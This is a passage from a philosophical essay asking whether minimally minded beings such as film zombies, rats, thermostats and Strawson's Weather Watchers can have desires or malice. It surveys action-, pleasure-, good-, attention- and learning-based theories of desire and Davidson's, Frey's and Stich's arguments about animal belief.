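# Desire and malice in beings without sophisticated cognition

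## The argument that a mindless being cannot be malicious

To desire something is to want it and so be inclined to bring it about. Malice, in the strict sense, is wanting another to come to harm for its own sake. People use both ideas to explain one another, but the ideas are harder to apply to much simpler beings, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a wasp that stings a child, or a chatbot that insults its user. Philosophers disagree about whether such beings want anything, and about what more it would take for the harm they do to count as malicious. A tempting answer to both questions is that a being with hardly any mind cannot want anything, so it cannot want anyone to suffer.

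The walking corpse of horror films is a useful test case because it hunts people persistently, yet hardly anyone blames it. Riley's *The Undead Gourmet* (2013) starts from a scene in George Romero's film *Dawn of the Dead* (1978) in which a zombie bites into his girlfriend's neck. Riley observes that viewers pity her and find him revolting, but they do not judge him any more than they would judge a wild animal, and they do not object when somebody destroys him. Riley thinks this is because zombies of this sort threaten people automatically, "without malice or forethought".

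In the 2006 essay collection *Zombies, Vampires, and Philosophy*, John Draeger excuses zombies because they "lack the cognitive sophistication to be held accountable". Riley, who quotes this passage, points out that Draeger does not say how much sophistication would be enough. Manuel Vargas, another contributor, goes further. Vargas thinks any undead that people encountered would be less likely to be evil than a living person picked at random.

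Two summaries of Vargas's essay give different grounds for its verdict. According to Kanerva and Koski (2019), in *Beings of Many Kinds*, Vargas argues that zombies and vampires harm people only as a means of getting brains or blood. According to Walters, in *Let the Undead In*, a review of the collection, Vargas argues that the undead lack the mental capacity for evil, although they do feel a need to hurt. Vargas may well hold both views, but they are separate excuses. A zombie's hunger is a desire, but not the kind that makes for evil. A need to hurt sounds closer to malice, so a zombie that has one can be excused only because it lacks the mental capacity for evil.

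The argument from a missing capacity has four steps:

1. Malice involves wanting another to come to harm.
2. Wanting anything requires some capacity, C.
3. This being lacks C.
4. Therefore this being has no malice.

The conclusion follows for any C, as long as C means the same thing in both places, but it is hard to find a C that makes both the second and third steps true. If C is something demanding, such as language, it is easy to show that a zombie lacks it but hard to show that wanting requires it. If C is something modest, such as keeping track of where the food is, it is easy to show that wanting requires it but hard to show that a zombie lacks it. The argument also implies that zombies cannot want brains, which most people drawn to it would be reluctant to accept, since zombies are popularly thought to want them.

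### Desire, belief and motive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces desire with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire disagree about which of these tendencies make up the desire and which merely accompany it.

To believe something is to take it to be true, as when Nora believes that there is tea in the tin. Philosophers often compare beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if they match the world, and desires to commands, which somebody fulfils by changing the world to match them. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes a widespread account on which desire is simply the state that works together with belief to produce action, and no particular feeling is essential to it.

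Most philosophers treat both belief and desire as propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. On this view, Nora wants *that she drink some tea soon*. The phrasing is clumsy, but it makes clear that she would be satisfied by drinking tea and not by owning a cup she never drinks. The encyclopedia extends the point to an owl that wants a vole, since some outcomes seem to satisfy that desire and others do not.

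A motive is whatever actually moves someone to act, and the same act can come from different motives. A desire is intrinsic when someone wants a thing for its own sake, and instrumental when they want it as a means to something else. Someone can also want a thing in both ways. The father in the encyclopedia's example wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Similarly, a poisoner may want a rich uncle dead out of hatred even while also wanting the inheritance.

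### Two kinds of zombie

A philosophical zombie is almost the reverse of a film zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* defines it as an imaginary creature exactly like a human being in every physical respect but without conscious experience. It talks, plans and winces, but it lacks phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of the mind, such as how coffee smells to someone or how a burn hurts. Few people, if any, think such creatures exist. Philosophers use them mainly to ask whether the physical facts about a body determine the facts about its experience.

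Film zombies, easily recognized by their shambling walk and their appetite, have little intelligence but may still have experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers, who did the most to make the philosophical zombie famous, remarks in *Zombies on the Web* that flesh may taste like something to Hollywood zombies. *Zombies on the Web* also distinguishes these from the zombies of Haitian tradition, people whom a sorcerer has robbed of their free will. In *FYI*, a Popular Science column on whether zombies are conscious, the psychiatrist Steven Schlozman compares them to crocodiles, which are aware of their surroundings and respond to them even if they are not conscious in the way humans are.

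So a film zombie is called mindless because it is stupid, and a philosophical zombie because it has no conscious experience, however cleverly it talks. An argument that one of them cannot be malicious may not apply to the other.

### Four candidates for the missing capacity

Suppose that C is belief. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. His theory mentions belief because, if a tendency to behave in some way were enough for wanting, a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. On this theory a being without beliefs wants nothing, which supports the claim that wanting requires C.

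It is less clear that the zombie has no beliefs. Laboratorium's *Zombie Philosophy* (2007), a blog post, applies the intentional stance, in which one predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Seen this way, a zombie appears to want the brains of the living. It can tell the living from the undead and get past small obstacles to reach the living, which puts it level with many animals. One could reply that this is only tracking and that belief requires more, but the more belief requires, the harder it is to maintain that an owl needs beliefs in order to want a vole.

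With language as C, the problem moves to the other premise. Descartes, who thought animals were automata, proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a person: whether it could use language creatively, and whether it could act suitably in arbitrarily varied situations. Film zombies mostly do not speak, and they would fail both tests. But these were tests for distinctively human behaviour, and failing them does not by itself show that a being wants nothing. One might add that desires are propositional attitudes and that only a speaker can grasp propositions. In that case zombies want nothing, but neither do owls or thirsty dogs. Anyone who finds that incredible can answer that some desires are simply for things, such as tea or voles, or that talk of propositions describes a structure that an animal's mind can have without words.

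Reflection is a worse candidate than either. Ho, in *What's So Bad About Being A Zombie?* (2013), argues that a zombie's life lacks meaning because zombies do not reflect on their choices and do not choose to want brains. That may be right, but it presupposes that zombies want brains. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that we are persons, with cares, loves and free will, because we can form second-order desires, which are desires about our own desires. Someone kept awake by a drunk in the street may want to yell at him and also want not to act on that urge. It does not follow that a creature without second-order desires has no ordinary ones, since a person must have the urge to yell before they can want not to act on it. Reflection may still matter a great deal to whether a being is responsible for what it does.

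The remaining possibility is that desire requires consciousness. Galen Strawson, who defends a theory of desire based on pleasure, holds that no state can be a desire *for* anything in a being that is not conscious. If he is right, a philosophical zombie wants nothing, even when it says it wants tea. The argument does not settle whether a film zombie has desires, because nobody has shown that it feels nothing when it eats.

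Another argument from consciousness reaches the same conclusion by way of blame. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that a being which functions exactly as we do could do everything we can do, including deliberate and control itself, even if it felt nothing. Since some of these abilities are enough to make us responsible for our actions, such a being would be responsible too. Levy concludes that responsibility cannot require phenomenal consciousness. He thinks it requires access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning, report and action.

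Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, replies that Levy begs the question by assuming that the zombie can do everything we can. Madva draws on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which put resentment, gratitude and similar feelings at the centre of moral responsibility. Resentment is a response to the good or ill will that people show one another. A philosophical zombie can shout that it will never forgive you, but it feels no rage, and on this view it has no "qualitatively good or ill wills for others to care about". The argument depends on the word "qualitatively", because a zombie that schemed for years to ruin a rival, and turned down every profitable distraction, would have something that worked just like ill will. Whether that would be real ill will depends on whether ill will has to be felt, and Madva concedes that both sides of this dispute rely on contested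 intuitions.

### Desire, malice and blame

This discussion has mixed three questions: whether a being has desires at all, whether it has the particular desire that makes for malice, and whether anyone can fairly blame it. Draeger's remark about accountability addresses only blame. The four-step argument is an attempt to settle whether the being is malicious by settling what it desires. Viewers who forgive the zombie are expressing an opinion about blame, which doesn't imply a theory of desire.

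The most natural view of the ordinary film zombie is that it has desires but no malice, and that nobody can fairly blame it. A being can lack malice even if it has desires. If a zombie would be just as happy to eat a brain from a butcher's tray, the harm it does to people is only incidental to getting food. Some zombies do insist on living victims, but wanting fresh food is different from wanting the victim to suffer, just as people who swallow live oysters don't usually wish them harm.

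This suggests a more modest argument, in which the second step says only that wanting *another's harm for its own sake* requires some capacity, perhaps a grasp of what harm is or of the other as something that can suffer it. A creature could lack that capacity and still be very hungry. The modest version allows that the zombie wants to eat, and it is easier to believe than the claim that the zombie wants nothing.

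These answers will not apply to every zombie. Gibson (2014), in *Zombie Philosophy*, warns against generalising about zombies, since some fictional ones cannot handle simple objects while others play video games with old friends. Riley's most instructive case is Danny, the bridegroom in *Zombie Honeymoon* (2004), who catches a zombie infection but stays lucid for a while. Danny knows that it is wrong to kill and eat people. He tries to kill as few as he can before the couple move to Portugal, but he cannot stop. Riley compares him to an addict and counts the compulsion in his favour, but still blames him because he knew what he was doing and took no steps to prevent the next death. Danny wishes his victims no harm, so if Riley is right, a being can be blameworthy without malice.

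Draeger's treatment of vampires also depends on what the creature can choose. According to Walters's account of it, Louis in *Interview with the Vampire* can feed on animals instead of people, and awareness of this option is a reason to hold vampires responsible for what they do. That awareness is not evidence that a vampire who keeps drinking from people enjoys their distress.

It is harder to say whether malice can occur without blame. Riley mentions a boy in the comic *The Walking Dead* who has grown up where killing zombies is routine and who stabs his twin brother for no apparent reason. An adult says that the boy does not understand murder. That is a reason to hesitate before blaming him, but he may still have wanted his brother to be hurt.

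## Theories of desire and which beings each one admits

Someone who wants tea tends to act, feel, judge and pay attention in certain ways. Philosophers have built a theory of desire around each of these tendencies. In people the tendencies usually occur together, so it rarely matters which theory is right, but it matters more for beings that have only one of them.

Four such beings make useful tests. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when it is warm enough. A rat runs from cats and seeks the company of other rats. A film zombie pursues the living and gets round small obstacles, but suppose that this one never learns anything and falls into the same pit every night. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines a race called the Weather Watchers, who live fixed to one spot and care a great deal about the weather there. They can feel, think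 and form beliefs, and Strawson takes them to have desires too. But they cannot behave in any way, and are not even disposed to, because they lack the necessary physiology. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes Strawson's description of them.

### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the simple action-based theory, *a being desires p if it is disposed to act so as to bring p about*, where p is any state of affairs, such as having a mango. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The theory refers to dispositions, which are tendencies that appear only under the right conditions, because someone can want a thing without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango and would get one if it were less trouble, but she has none in the house and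 doesn't feel like going out.

Some version of this is the most widely held theory of desire. In their *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call it the main dogma of the subject and complain that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed it and rarely defended it in detail.

On the simple theory, the rat and the zombie plainly have desires and the Weather Watchers have none. The thermostat is harder to classify because it is disposed to keep the room at twenty degrees. Philosophers usually state the theory for organisms, which excludes the thermostat but doesn't explain what it lacks. Denying that switching on a boiler is really acting doesn't help if acting means doing something because one wants to, since the theory then explains desire in terms of desire.

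The same difficulty arises with the woman who stutters without wanting to. Smith's theory deals with both cases by bringing in belief. It holds that *a being desires p if it is disposed to do whatever it believes likely to bring p about*. Janet will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. The woman's stutter doesn't depend on what she thinks would make her stutter, and a thermostat presumably believes nothing. The rat and the zombie still qualify if keeping track of food is enough for belief. Donald Davidson, who thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, would exclude them.

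Dennis Stampe objected with the case of a nervous tennis player. The player believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief makes him serve that way. So he is disposed to do something he believes will cause a double fault, although he doesn't want one. A defender of Smith can reply that the word "whatever" requires a disposition to do anything the player believes would cause a double fault, and he has no tendency to hit the ball into the crowd, which would work just as well. This reply handles the ordinary case, but not the case of a player so nervous that he tends to fault in every way he thinks of.

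Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have a better answer. On their function-based theory, *a being desires p if it is in a state whose function is to produce actions that bring p about*. A state can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does, and it can have effects outside its function. The player's belief causes double faults, but causing them isn't its function, so on this theory the belief isn't a desire to double-fault.

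If a theory of desire includes functions, whether a being has desires depends partly on its history. The rat still has desires, since evolution gave rats states that get them fed and keep them away from cats. A thermostat's function comes from its makers, so it has no desires if only biological functions count. The zombie is a harder case because its hunger had a function while it was alive, but its appetite for brains is new. If an infection causes the appetite because biting spreads the infection, the function seems to belong to the infection. The Weather Watchers have no desires if their ancestors were also rooted to the ground, but if they descend from creatures that walked, they might have desires that can no longer serve their function.

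### Wanting what no action could bring about

Action-based theories also seem to exclude some desires. People can want never to have been born, pi to be a rational number, or a committee to decide in their favour whatever they themselves do. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, adds wanting the past to be different and wanting something to happen on a distant planet. Nothing they do could bring these things about, so it is hard to see how wanting them could be a disposition to act.

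The easiest reply is that these are only wishes. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Smith, he doesn't regard hopes and wishes as a deep problem, and restates his theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader term that covers hopes, wishes and desires.

Milligan argues that such desires can be perfectly serious. Suppose a man's best friend has worked for years on a theory about a strange substance on a distant planet. The man wants his friend to be right. Once he understands that his friend's theory is that the substance is water, he wants it to be water, although he has no interest of his own in the matter and can do nothing about it. Milligan says this desire has "a borrowed seriousness".

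One could also reply that the man has the required disposition because he *would* act if he believed he could make the theory true. But almost anything would do almost anything under some conditions. Strawson therefore proposed, and Milligan agrees, that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody organised it into Milligan. This limit also rules out saying that the Weather Watchers are disposed to act because they would act if they had limbs.

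Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend an action-based theory, deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. As Atheist Ethicist reports their view, someone desires p only if there is at least one kind of action that they don't think useless for bringing p about. This position is consistent, but it doesn't settle which beings can be malicious. A Weather Watcher that longed for hail to flatten its neighbour would seem malicious, even though it could never do anything to harm them. If its longing is only a wish, then some malice consists of wishes, and an action-based theory of desire doesn't tell us which beings can have wishes.

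### Desire as pleasure

A being can also act without seeming to have a desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on, but Smith's theory implies that he does, since he will presumably turn whichever knob he believes will work. A defender of Smith's theory can accept this and say that Radioman has a very odd desire.

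Others conclude that he lacks enjoyment. On the pleasure-based theory, *a being desires p if it is disposed to feel pleased when p seems to be the case and displeased when it doesn't*. The theory also distinguishes people who do something because they want to from people who do it only because they judge it right.

On this theory, the Weather Watchers have desires, which is what Strawson invented them to show. The rat has desires if it can feel pleasure, and the zombie has them if it enjoys the taste of flesh. The thermostat has none, and on Strawson's view improving its machinery wouldn't give it any unless that also gave it experience. In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of *Mental Reality*, Strawson holds that only beings with experience have any mental properties, though he offers this as an intuition, not an argument.

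Carolyn Morillo based her pleasure theory of desire on neuroscience. She argued that pleasure is the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, by the brain's reward system, and that this release combines with belief to cause action. Since philosophers assign that role to desire, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of a 2025 book, takes a desire to be a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Carruthers thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain signals about sugar and fat. If so, a zombie that felt nothing might still want to eat brains.

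A common objection is that pleasure looks more like a result of getting what one wants than like the wanting itself. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, disagrees, and thinks desire is a favourable attitude only because of the pleasure it disposes people to feel. Smithies ties desire to the pleasure of imagining a thing, not the pleasure of believing that one has it. In one of Smithies's examples, Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but would lose interest if she found out whether she will get the chance. She enjoys imagining watching it, but isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, doubts that the pleasure of imagining something can account for desiring it, because people enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they happened.

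Roughley also uses Strawson's method against him. If we can imagine the Weather Watchers without the capacity to act and still find that they have desires, we can also imagine them without the capacity for pleasure. These Disaffected Weather Watchers still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but they feel nothing either way. Strawson has a "sense" that such beings would desire nothing, and Roughley objects that Strawson never explains why.

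On Roughley's own view, to want p is to have the attitude one might express by saying "Let it be the case that p". Cleaners who want to empty an office bin have accepted a standard that comes with the job, and need not look forward to meeting it. Desire in this sense requires belief, because a being can't set a standard for how things are to be without some conception of things being that way. So whether the rat and the zombie can have desires again depends on what counts as belief.

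Roughley concedes that people might not call what is left in the Disaffected Weather Watchers "wanting". That seems right, and it suggests that pleasure and action may both belong in the theory. Sinhababu (2005) combines them in *What desire is*. On this account, someone who desires a thing will do whatever she believes at that moment can bring it about, and her beliefs about it also affect how she feels, for instance by pleasing her when it starts to seem more likely. The ordinary Weather Watchers trivially meet the action condition, because they never believe that anything they could do would help, but the Disaffected ones fail the feeling condition.

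### Desire as seeing something as good

Radioman also sees nothing good in turning on radios, and some philosophers think this is why he doesn't really desire to do it. But they can't simply equate desiring something with believing it good. Gary Watson described an exhausted mother who, for a moment, wants to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She doesn't believe this would be good, and the thought disturbs her. David Lewis argued that equating desires with such beliefs also leads to contradictions within standard decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires in different ways.

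Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid both problems by comparing desire to perception. On their view, *a being desires p if p appears good to it*. Just as a stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, drowning the baby can look good for a moment to someone who knows it isn't. T. M. Scanlon's version concerns reasons instead of goodness, and treats motivating desires as judgements about what one has reason to do. Alex Gregory holds that a desire to do something is a belief that one has a reason to do it. McCormack (2023) compares his view with Stampe's and Oddie's.

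Things can appear good to the Weather Watchers, but a thermostat has no appearances. The rat is a problem for the theory that desiring something involves its appearing good, because a rat seems to want to get away from the cat but also seems to have no notion of goodness. If a rat can want things without that notion, it is unclear why people should need it.

Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, answers a similar objection about toddlers, who want many things before they have the concept "good". She draws on research in which infants look surprised when one solid object appears to pass through another, which suggests that they are sensitive to solidity before they have a proper concept of a physical object. Hawkins proposes that feelings work similarly. A small child may feel that reaching for a toy is the fitting response to it, and this feeling presents the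 toy as good even though the child couldn't judge that it is. Hawkins doesn't extend this to newborns, who in her view have drives and reflexes but can't yet focus on an object well enough to desire it.

The rat could qualify in the same way if its feelings have this structure. But Hawkins offers the structure as a hypothesis about children, and a rat's running from a cat is poor evidence for it, since a reflex alone could produce the same behaviour. The case for the zombie is weaker still, because nobody knows whether it feels anything.

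Scanlon's theory is about attention. *A being desires p if the thought of p keeps occurring to it in a favourable light, so that its attention keeps going to apparent reasons for p.* Scanlon offers this as one sufficient condition for having a desire, mainly for desires that are active at the time. The Weather Watchers could easily desire sunshine in this sense. The zombie doesn't desire to eat brains in this sense, because although it may think about them constantly, it doesn't dwell on considerations in favour of eating them.

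Scanlon describes a specific kind of attention, which is noticing reasons. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that if Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will also notice news of the game and people talking about it, and this seems just as much a part of wanting. If Scanlon's theory included these other kinds of attention, a rat listening for a cat would qualify as having a desire, and so would a zombie that turned its head at every human voice.

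### Desire as a way of learning

Fred Dretske connected desire with learning, and Timothy Schroeder developed the idea into a full theory, on which *a being desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning*. In this kind of learning, someone who gets a good response to a remark in class, for example, becomes more likely to speak up again. The learner need not be aware of learning.

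Pober explains the mechanism. The reward system keeps estimates of how rewarding various things are. It uses them to predict how much reward is coming, works out how much has actually arrived, and produces a signal from the difference:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

If a rat expects 2 units of reward from pressing a lever and gets 5, the signal is +3. The system raises its estimate, and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever again. If it expects 5 and gets 2, the signal is −3 and the opposite happens. A fully expected meal produces no signal, but the rat doesn't stop wanting food. Schroeder identifies the desire for food with the lasting organisation that lets representations of food contribute to such signals, rather than with any single signal.

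Schroeder argues that desire is whatever in the brain causes its familiar effects, and that research suggests the reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. Morillo took the activity of this same system to be pleasure itself, while Schroeder takes pleasure to be one of its effects.

On this theory, the rat clearly has desires and the ordinary thermostat has none. The Weather Watchers have desires if they learn from reward, but Strawson doesn't specify whether they do. The zombie that never learns has none, however forcefully it acts. Schroeder could say it acts from habit, since one of his objections to action-based theories is that habits also move people to act.

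The theory also has the strange result that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, as long as it represented them and learned from them in the right way. It wouldn't enjoy the sun, mind the clouds or be inclined to do anything about either. Schroeder's defenders can reply that science often finds things without their usual signs, and that people's ordinary ideas about desire shouldn't settle what it is. This reply would be more persuasive if the science alone led to Schroeder's theory, but *Three Faces of Desire*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2004 book of the same name, argues that it doesn't. According to the review, he conflates the technical sense of "reward", meaning whatever reinforces behaviour, with the ordinary sense, meaning something one wants. The review also objects that, on his theory, a hungry child who reaches for a roll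 wants it only as a means of keeping things such as blood sugar near their set levels.

Schroeder later defended a version of the theory with Nomy Arpaly, on which to desire something is for the reward system to treat it as a reward when it comes. Pober doubts this because of cases like that of Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting, but tries them out of politeness and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted them all along. Pober therefore identifies desire with the *expectation* of reward. On this view, the zombie might desire brains after all, if it has a fixed expectation that they will be rewarding and has merely lost the ability to revise it.

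### How much mind desire needs

Side by side, the verdicts are as follows.

| Theory | Thermostat | Rat | Zombie that never learns | Weather Watchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based | Yes, if it acts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief-involving | No, unless it has beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs | No |
| Function-based | No, if only biological functions count | Yes | Depends on where its appetite came from | No, unless their ancestors could act |
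| Pleasure-based | No | Yes, if it feels pleasure | Only if it feels pleasure | Yes |
| Good-based | No | Only if it needs no concept of good | Only if things can seem good to it | Yes |
| Attention-based | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Learning-based | No | Yes | No | Yes, if they learn from reward |

How much of a mind a being needs to want something depends largely on the theory of desire. The most widely held theories require little. None of the action-based ones explicitly requires language, reflection or consciousness, and the simple version doesn't even require belief. Someone who thinks the zombie is too mindless to want brains therefore has to set a high standard for belief or adopt a less popular theory. Schroeder's theory excludes the zombie most clearly, but it does so because the zombie cannot learn, which is probably not what people mean by "mindless".

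Holistic theories say that a being has a desire if it has enough of the usual features, rather than any particular one. These features include acting to get something, enjoying it, attending to it and finding it good. For functionalists such as Lewis, the desire is an inner state that plays enough of these roles. For interpretationists such as Davidson, having the desire consists in the creature's behaviour as a whole making sense on the assumption that it has the desire. The rat has most of the features on most lists. The Weather Watchers have nearly everything except action, but an interpreter would have no behaviour to go on. The thermostat has one feature at best. The zombie has more, but nobody has said how many are enough, so there may be no definite answer to whether it wants brains.

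## Arguments that desire requires belief, language or reflection

If desire involves belief, one can deny that the rat and the zombie want anything by denying that they have beliefs. Donald Davidson and R. G. Frey both argued this way about animals, on the grounds that belief requires language. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raised the different problem that nobody seems able to say exactly what an animal believes or wants. These philosophers had dogs and cats in mind, but their arguments apply just as well to a zombie that can only groan.

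### Davidson on surprise

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues roughly as follows:

1. A being has desires only if it has beliefs.
2. A being has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A being has the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. Therefore a being without language has no desires.

The first step rests on Davidson's view that a creature cannot have beliefs, desires or intentions without having all three. Nora's desire for tea takes her to the kitchen only because she believes the tea is there. Davidson also thought that each belief depends on many others. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he asks whether some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, he thinks it is not certain that they were thinking about the earth at all.

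Davidson tests this on a story Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog misses this, puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. We would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Since there is no cat in the oak for the dog to respond to, explaining its behaviour seems to require a false belief.

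Davidson replies that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this. Davidson adds that the dog could hardly have a thought about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow and need water. One could answer that the dog has a small network of beliefs about trees, for instance that cats can climb them, that dogs can't, and that they stay where they are. Davidson's point doesn't show how large the network has to be, or that the believer must be able to put it into words.

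The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and third steps, which Davidson defends by discussing surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, the man must notice that his belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so he must have the concept of belief. Davidson also thinks that anyone who has beliefs must be able to be surprised in this way. He thinks people learn the difference between what someone believes and how things are by talking with others about a world they share, though he admits he can't show that this is the only way to learn it.

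Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from correcting a mistake to thinking of it as a mistake. If Malcolm's dog sees the cat in the maple, it will presumably leave the oak. It will have replaced one belief about the cat with another, and neither is about beliefs. Similarly, a rat can produce the learning signal in Schroeder's theory without having the concept of expectation. Davidson could reply that this isn't really surprise, but then he would need another reason to think that every believer must be capable of real surprise.

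Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the phrase "concept of belief" is ambiguous. It could mean an understanding of beliefs as states of mind, which a child needs in order to predict that someone will look for a toy where they wrongly think it is. Perhaps this understanding requires language, but it is hard to accept that younger children who lack it have no beliefs. The phrase could also mean a more modest sense that things are a certain way regardless of what one thinks. It is easier to accept that every believer has this sense, but much less clear that it requires language. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

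*Animal Belief* (2000) rejects Davidson's argument but defends the same conclusion. It argues that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world, and that both abilities require language. Malcolm's dog may well fail this test, because when it finally sees the cat in the maple, it may not know whether it was wrong before or the cat has moved. Still, a being's beliefs or the world could change even if the being couldn't tell which had changed.

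### Frey on sentences

Frey's simpler argument, in *Interests and Rights* (1980), uses the example of a book collector who wants to own a Gutenberg Bible. Frey says she wants one because she believes her collection lacks one, which means she believes that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. He concludes that animals, which have no sentences to regard as true, have no beliefs and therefore no desires of this kind. MDWiki's *Raymond Frey* quotes him applying this to a cat. For Frey, a cat believes the door is locked only if it holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true, and he sees no reason to credit a cat or a human infant with that.

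The claim about sentences is hard to defend. A German speaker and an English speaker can both believe that the door is locked even if there is no sentence they both understand. The claim may also lead to an infinite regress. If believing that the door is locked means believing that a sentence is true, then believing that the sentence is true presumably means believing that a further sentence is true, and so on. MDWiki reports the objection that humans could not have developed language without already having some beliefs.

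Desire probably doesn't always require a belief about what one lacks, either. A thirsty dog can want water without first believing that it has none. Frey posed a dilemma about such "simple desires". If the dog is aware that it has the desire, it must be self-conscious, and he denied that it is. If the dog is not aware of this, all its desires are unconscious, and he doubted that this made sense. But a dog may be conscious of the water and feel drawn to it without being aware of itself as wanting it.

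In a passage that the blog post *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reproduces, Frey says that animals are conscious and can suffer. He thinks they lack the "reflective awareness" that lets people see their experiences and acts as their own, and therefore aren't responsible for what they do. Unless simple desires exist after all, his view has the awkward implication that a dog with its paw in a trap suffers but doesn't want to get out, because it has no beliefs about the trap. Anyone attracted to the pleasure-based theory will reject this, because on that theory the dog's desire to get out consists largely in its distress at being trapped.

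### What exactly does the dog want?

Stich describes a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then goes out and paws at the spot. It seems obvious that Fido believes there is a bone there and wants it. But Fido has no idea what bones are for or where they come from. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him. We would hesitate to say that a person this ignorant about bones had any beliefs about them. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying, so it seems we can't say what Fido believes or wants.

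The philosopher David Armstrong thought this showed only that we don't yet know enough about dogs. He held that someone who says "the dog believes that his master is at the door" refers to the dog's belief without giving its exact content, which animal psychologists might discover after generations of work. Stich replies by supposing that they learn precisely which shapes, textures and chemicals make Fido treat a thing as a bone. It would be even less plausible to say that Fido believes an object with that chemical composition is in front of him, since only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that. Stich thinks the real difficulty is that we can put a creature's beliefs into our words only if it shares much of our network of beliefs.

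Stich thinks the ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs, though people sometimes cite him as an opponent of animal belief. He borrows his answer from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Fido the dog has inner states that interact with perception, with desire and with one another just as beliefs do. But we can't say what those states are, and so can't easily say what would make them true. Stich doesn't conclude from this that Fido believes nothing. He notes that if every belief had to be one we could state, a scientist of the distant future whose theories were nothing like ours would have no beliefs about her own subject.

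Others think the problem comes from an exaggerated view of human belief. Starzak and Newen make this objection to both Davidson and Stich in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, and propose a notion of belief that comes in degrees. One of their criteria is that an animal can use what it knows about the world flexibly. In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, Hutto (2013) accepts that the most basic beliefs, in people as well as animals, have no content that could be true or false.

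Desires may be easier to identify than beliefs because we can find out what satisfies them. If Fido digs up the soy-coated fake bone, chews it for hours and stops searching, then he wanted something that could be either a bone or a good fake, a category for which English has no word. Human desires are often just as imprecise. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that language makes them look more exact than they are, and imagines a waiter who asks a customer ordering baked beans how many he would like. However, Dennett thinks some desires require language, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

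Whether a being can represent what it wants matters more for malice than for hunger. A zombie can want to eat brains without our concept of a brain, as long as it goes after them and eating them satisfies it. But wanting a person to be harmed seems to require some way of representing harm, and it is less obvious what would show that a zombie has one.

### The intentional stance

Davidson and Frey set a high standard for having beliefs and desires, while Dennett sets a very low one. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent.

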